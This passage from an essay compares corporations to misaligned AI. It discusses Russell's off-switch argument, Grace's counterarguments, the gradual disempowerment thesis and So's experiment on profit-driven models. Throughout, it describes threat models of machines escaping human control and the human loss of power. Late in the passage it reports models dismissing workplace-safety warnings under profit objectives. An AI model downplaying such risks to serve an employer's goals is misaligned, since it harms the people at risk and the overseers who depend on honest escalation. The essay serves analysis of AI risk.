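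The example makes misalignment vivid, since no oil company was set up to heat the planet. The word "outwitted" is harder to accept, because the industry could have won without being cleverer than anyone. Oil companies did lobby against climate policy, but they also sold something that billions of people wanted, and any country that burned less oil would have borne the whole cost of doing so while sharing the benefit with the rest of the world.

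Russell regarded the likeness as more than a figure of speech. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies the concept of an agent to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* puts economists who maximize corporate profits in the same tradition as engineers who minimize a cost function. In his view, a polluting company and a dangerous AI both result from the mistake of pursuing a fixed objective that somebody wrote down incompletely.

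According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of his BBC lectures, Russell thought it silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". That fits programmers well, but it is a poor description of voters, because companies help write the rules they live under, as Stross's examples of regulatory capture show. A chess program can't influence its rules in this way.

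Russell's remedy also fits AI better than it fits firms. He wants machines to be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case it is, the plan goes ahead only if it is worth 10. Letting the owner decide is therefore worth 6 on average, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

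Pellow, the imaginary biscuit company, has no such uncertainty. If its score is profit, an inspector who closes the wastewater pipe lowers that score and tells the company nothing new about its goal. A carbon tax, which Thornhill offered as the economists' equivalent, changes what a company will do by changing its costs, but it doesn't give the company a reason to welcome inspectors.

### Chiang after 2017

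Chiang returned to the subject in March 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for a New York Times podcast. He said that most fears of AI, and of technology in general, are best understood as fears of capitalism and how it will use technology against people. He asked how much anyone would fear a new technology in a world run like Denmark, with free health care and perhaps a basic income.

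This is a better argument than the one he had made about Musk and Gates, because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. It also helps separate fears about capitalism from fears about the technology itself. A Danish translator who loses her job to software will suffer less than an American one, so that fear is at least partly about capitalism. But a machine that escaped human control would be as bad for Denmark as for the United States. Chiang's test therefore leaves out the fear that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had, which Chiang thought unfounded for other reasons.

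By May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Chiang no longer wrote as though AI were mainly a fantasy of rich men. In The New Yorker he suggested thinking of AI as a management consultancy like McKinsey. Executives hire consultants partly so they can say the experts told them to cut jobs, and he expected them to use AI the same way. He thought the danger was companies with AI damaging the environment and the working class for shareholder value, not a factory machine covering the planet in paperclips. He also wrote that capitalism is the machine that will do anything to stop people from turning it off.

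The essay still dismisses the paperclip maximizer, but the danger it describes instead requires both AI and companies. The consultancy comparison has an advantage over "slow AI" because it keeps attention on the executive who wanted the advice, whereas describing corporations as machines can give him another excuse.

### Does the standard argument prove too much?

Katja Grace used corporations to test the case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She set out the usual argument that people will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that if they are, the future will probably be very bad.

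Then she put corporations in place of the AI systems. They pursue goals, they can do things that no individual can, and profit isn't the same as human welfare. The same conclusion should follow, yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity. She thought the argument pointed to real problems with corporations, but that it must be missing something if it also leads to that conclusion about them.

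Grace anticipated the obvious replies that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, and that they may not be clever or united enough to be so dangerous. She responded that the argument about AI must then include these differences as premises, and somebody has to show that they hold for AI. That seems right. Yudkowsky and Miles had already pointed out several of these differences, so a careful version of the argument still works. But it now depends on how much faster or cleverer than a company an AI would have to be before the usual restraints fail, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

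The reply *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that governments keep nuclear weapons away from companies, which suggests comparing AI to governments instead. Governments have no such authority above them, and they have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. If a superintelligent AI would also have no stronger power over it, governments are a better guide to its behaviour than corporations are.

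The fact that governments haven't destroyed the world so far is only weak evidence for reassurance. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. The reply repairs the argument for AI risk by adding its missing premise, that nobody can overrule the agent. It doesn't show that the premise will be true of AI, which depends on what people build and how much authority they give it.

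Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses the examples of rulers and traders, rather than firms, to reassure readers about AI. He writes that the problem of constraining a powerful agent "is not new" and applies three old ideas to a greedy superintelligence: competition between jurisdictions, trade on credit, and an all-encompassing interest in what other people produce.

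To illustrate the last idea, suppose a king can strip a province bare and get 300 once, or tax it and get 40 every year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the taxes are worth 400 to him today, so even a king with no conscience will leave the farmers their seed corn. In Thompson's model, an acquisitive superintelligence holds back from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions, though partial predation could still be very unpleasant. The king spares the farmers because the province produces nothing without them. If machines could work the same land and bring him 60 a year, he would do better without the farmers.

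### Companies that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about this same change, but they think it could happen without a king. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A company needs workers and customers who can pay, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so each has some reason to look after them whatever its official goals are. That reason weakens as AI replaces human labour and thought.

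At Pellow this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. The company replaces its purchasing manager with software that finds cheaper palm oil. She might have refused to deal with a supplier that used forced labour, or told a newspaper about the grease in the river. Next it automates the night shift, which could have gone on strike. Its rivals are doing the same, so a director who objects is asking Pellow to lose money. Eventually the company employs 40 people instead of 900. The other 860 buy fewer biscuits and have less to bargain with. The government now gets more of its revenue from companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to Pellow than to them.

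Problems in one system make the others worse, since companies with more money can influence both politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way without any machine rebelling, and they count that as an existential catastrophe even if it happens gradually.

Their argument gives the "slow" in "slow AI" a new importance. Corporations are slow because they run on people, and those people also do much to keep corporations tolerable. A company that replaces them with software becomes both faster and less accountable.

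Stross in 2001 and Kuipers in 2012 had imagined companies that ran without people. Scott Alexander did the same in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which starts from the DAO, a leaderless investment fund whose members voted on how to allocate its money. He didn't find the fund itself very interesting, but he thought better AI might take over a chief executive's decisions, and that the end goal was "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves".

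*Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known recent work to treat firms and AI together, cites Alexander's post and Russell's 2019 book, and it credits Leggett on corporations. It doesn't cite Stross, Doctorow or Chiang, so it gives the famous phrase no credit. Its six authors may have come to the idea through academic work and AI safety blogs, or they may have known the phrase and had no use for it, but the reference list doesn't show which.

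*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper but doubts how much of the danger is new. It accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that losing this constraint would be frightening. But it argues that the paths in the paper still depend on misaligned AI, and finds them much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. The objection has some force, because AI advisers that really served Pellow's former workers would have warned them early and helped them organise. The advice would be less useful, though, to people who had already lost their wages and owned no shares.

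Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption is fair to question, because an economy that impoverishes its customers may struggle to pay for the next generation of data centres, unless most of its customers are by then automated companies.

### One sentence about profit

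Managers may hope to control AI agents as they control staff. *From Firms to Computation* treats both tasks as a single "agential-alignment problem", which is to get semi-autonomous agents, human or not, to serve the organisation's goals instead of their own. One of its tools is penalties that rise with repeated offences. But even if this worked, it would align the AI only with the company. An obedient agent at Pellow would pursue Pellow's profit without making the fish any better off.

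*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment on what happens when a company gives an AI a corporate goal. It compares the results with principal-agent problems, in which somebody hired to act for others, such as a manager acting for shareholders, serves them badly. The paper doesn't call companies slow AIs, but its experiment bears on the idea of a joint danger, which predicts that an AI with a corporate goal will start to share a company's blind spots.

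In So's experiment, eight language models, each from a different developer, worked as financial assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document containing an ambiguous warning and an expert's reassurance. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the threshold of five for telling the board. One version of the prompt gave no further instruction. A second made profitability the model's primary objective and told it neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious ones. A third spelled out the costs of both mistakes. The experiment ran every combination of three documents, three versions and eight models 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

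The models recommended telling the board 74.4 percent of the time without the profit objective and 60.5 percent with it, or 66.0 percent in the version that spelled out the costs. As judged by a panel of three AI models, including one of the eight being tested, the share of answers accepting the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points. Over 99 percent of the tested models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger. But the share that used financial reasons to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 percent, while the share that used them to support escalation fell from 56.0 to 46.1 percent.

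This is uncomfortably like the complaint against Meta, which alleged that the company knew about a harm and put engagement first. The resemblance is easy to overstate, because So chose documents that a competent reviewer could judge either way, so a calmer answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Every model escalated when the danger was plain. He also had no comparison group of human managers, who may well do worse.

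Other ordinary business objectives also had much the same effect as profit. In a follow-up with 3,240 trials on four models, So removed the warnings about escalating too much or too little and varied only the objective. Profit raised the share of permissive answers by 8.3 points, growth and efficiency each raised it by 9.7, and "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2. An instruction to pursue safety alone had almost no effect. These results suggest that a company is unlikely to solve the problem with gentler wording, and they weaken the case for blaming shareholder value in particular.

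OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by 20.7 points in the main experiment, while models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly shifted at all. In a small preliminary test, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. So an AI doesn't have to pick up its employer's priorities in this way. That is some comfort to people who think AI is manageable, although the employer chooses which model to use.

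### The premise that AI was far away

In 2017 Stross saw little sign that anyone would soon build a human-like AI, and Chiang thought superintelligence too vague an idea to fear. Even Russell, who was worried, wrote in *Human Compatible* that success was "quite unlikely" within a few years, and in 2022 he still found the understanding of language systems "brittle and often parrot-like". The assumption that powerful AI was remote has not lasted. By late 2026 AI agents were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person days, and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They were also cheap to run. Repeating all 3,600 trials of So's main experiment would cost about $123, by his estimate. This most weakens the claim that AI is a distraction from firms, because that claim depended on AI being remote as well as on firms being harmful. Doctorow's plan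 to deal with the companies first and the "evil god" afterwards also depended on AI being remote. The evidence that companies hurt people is as good as it was in 2017, but many of those companies now use AI to decide what to do.
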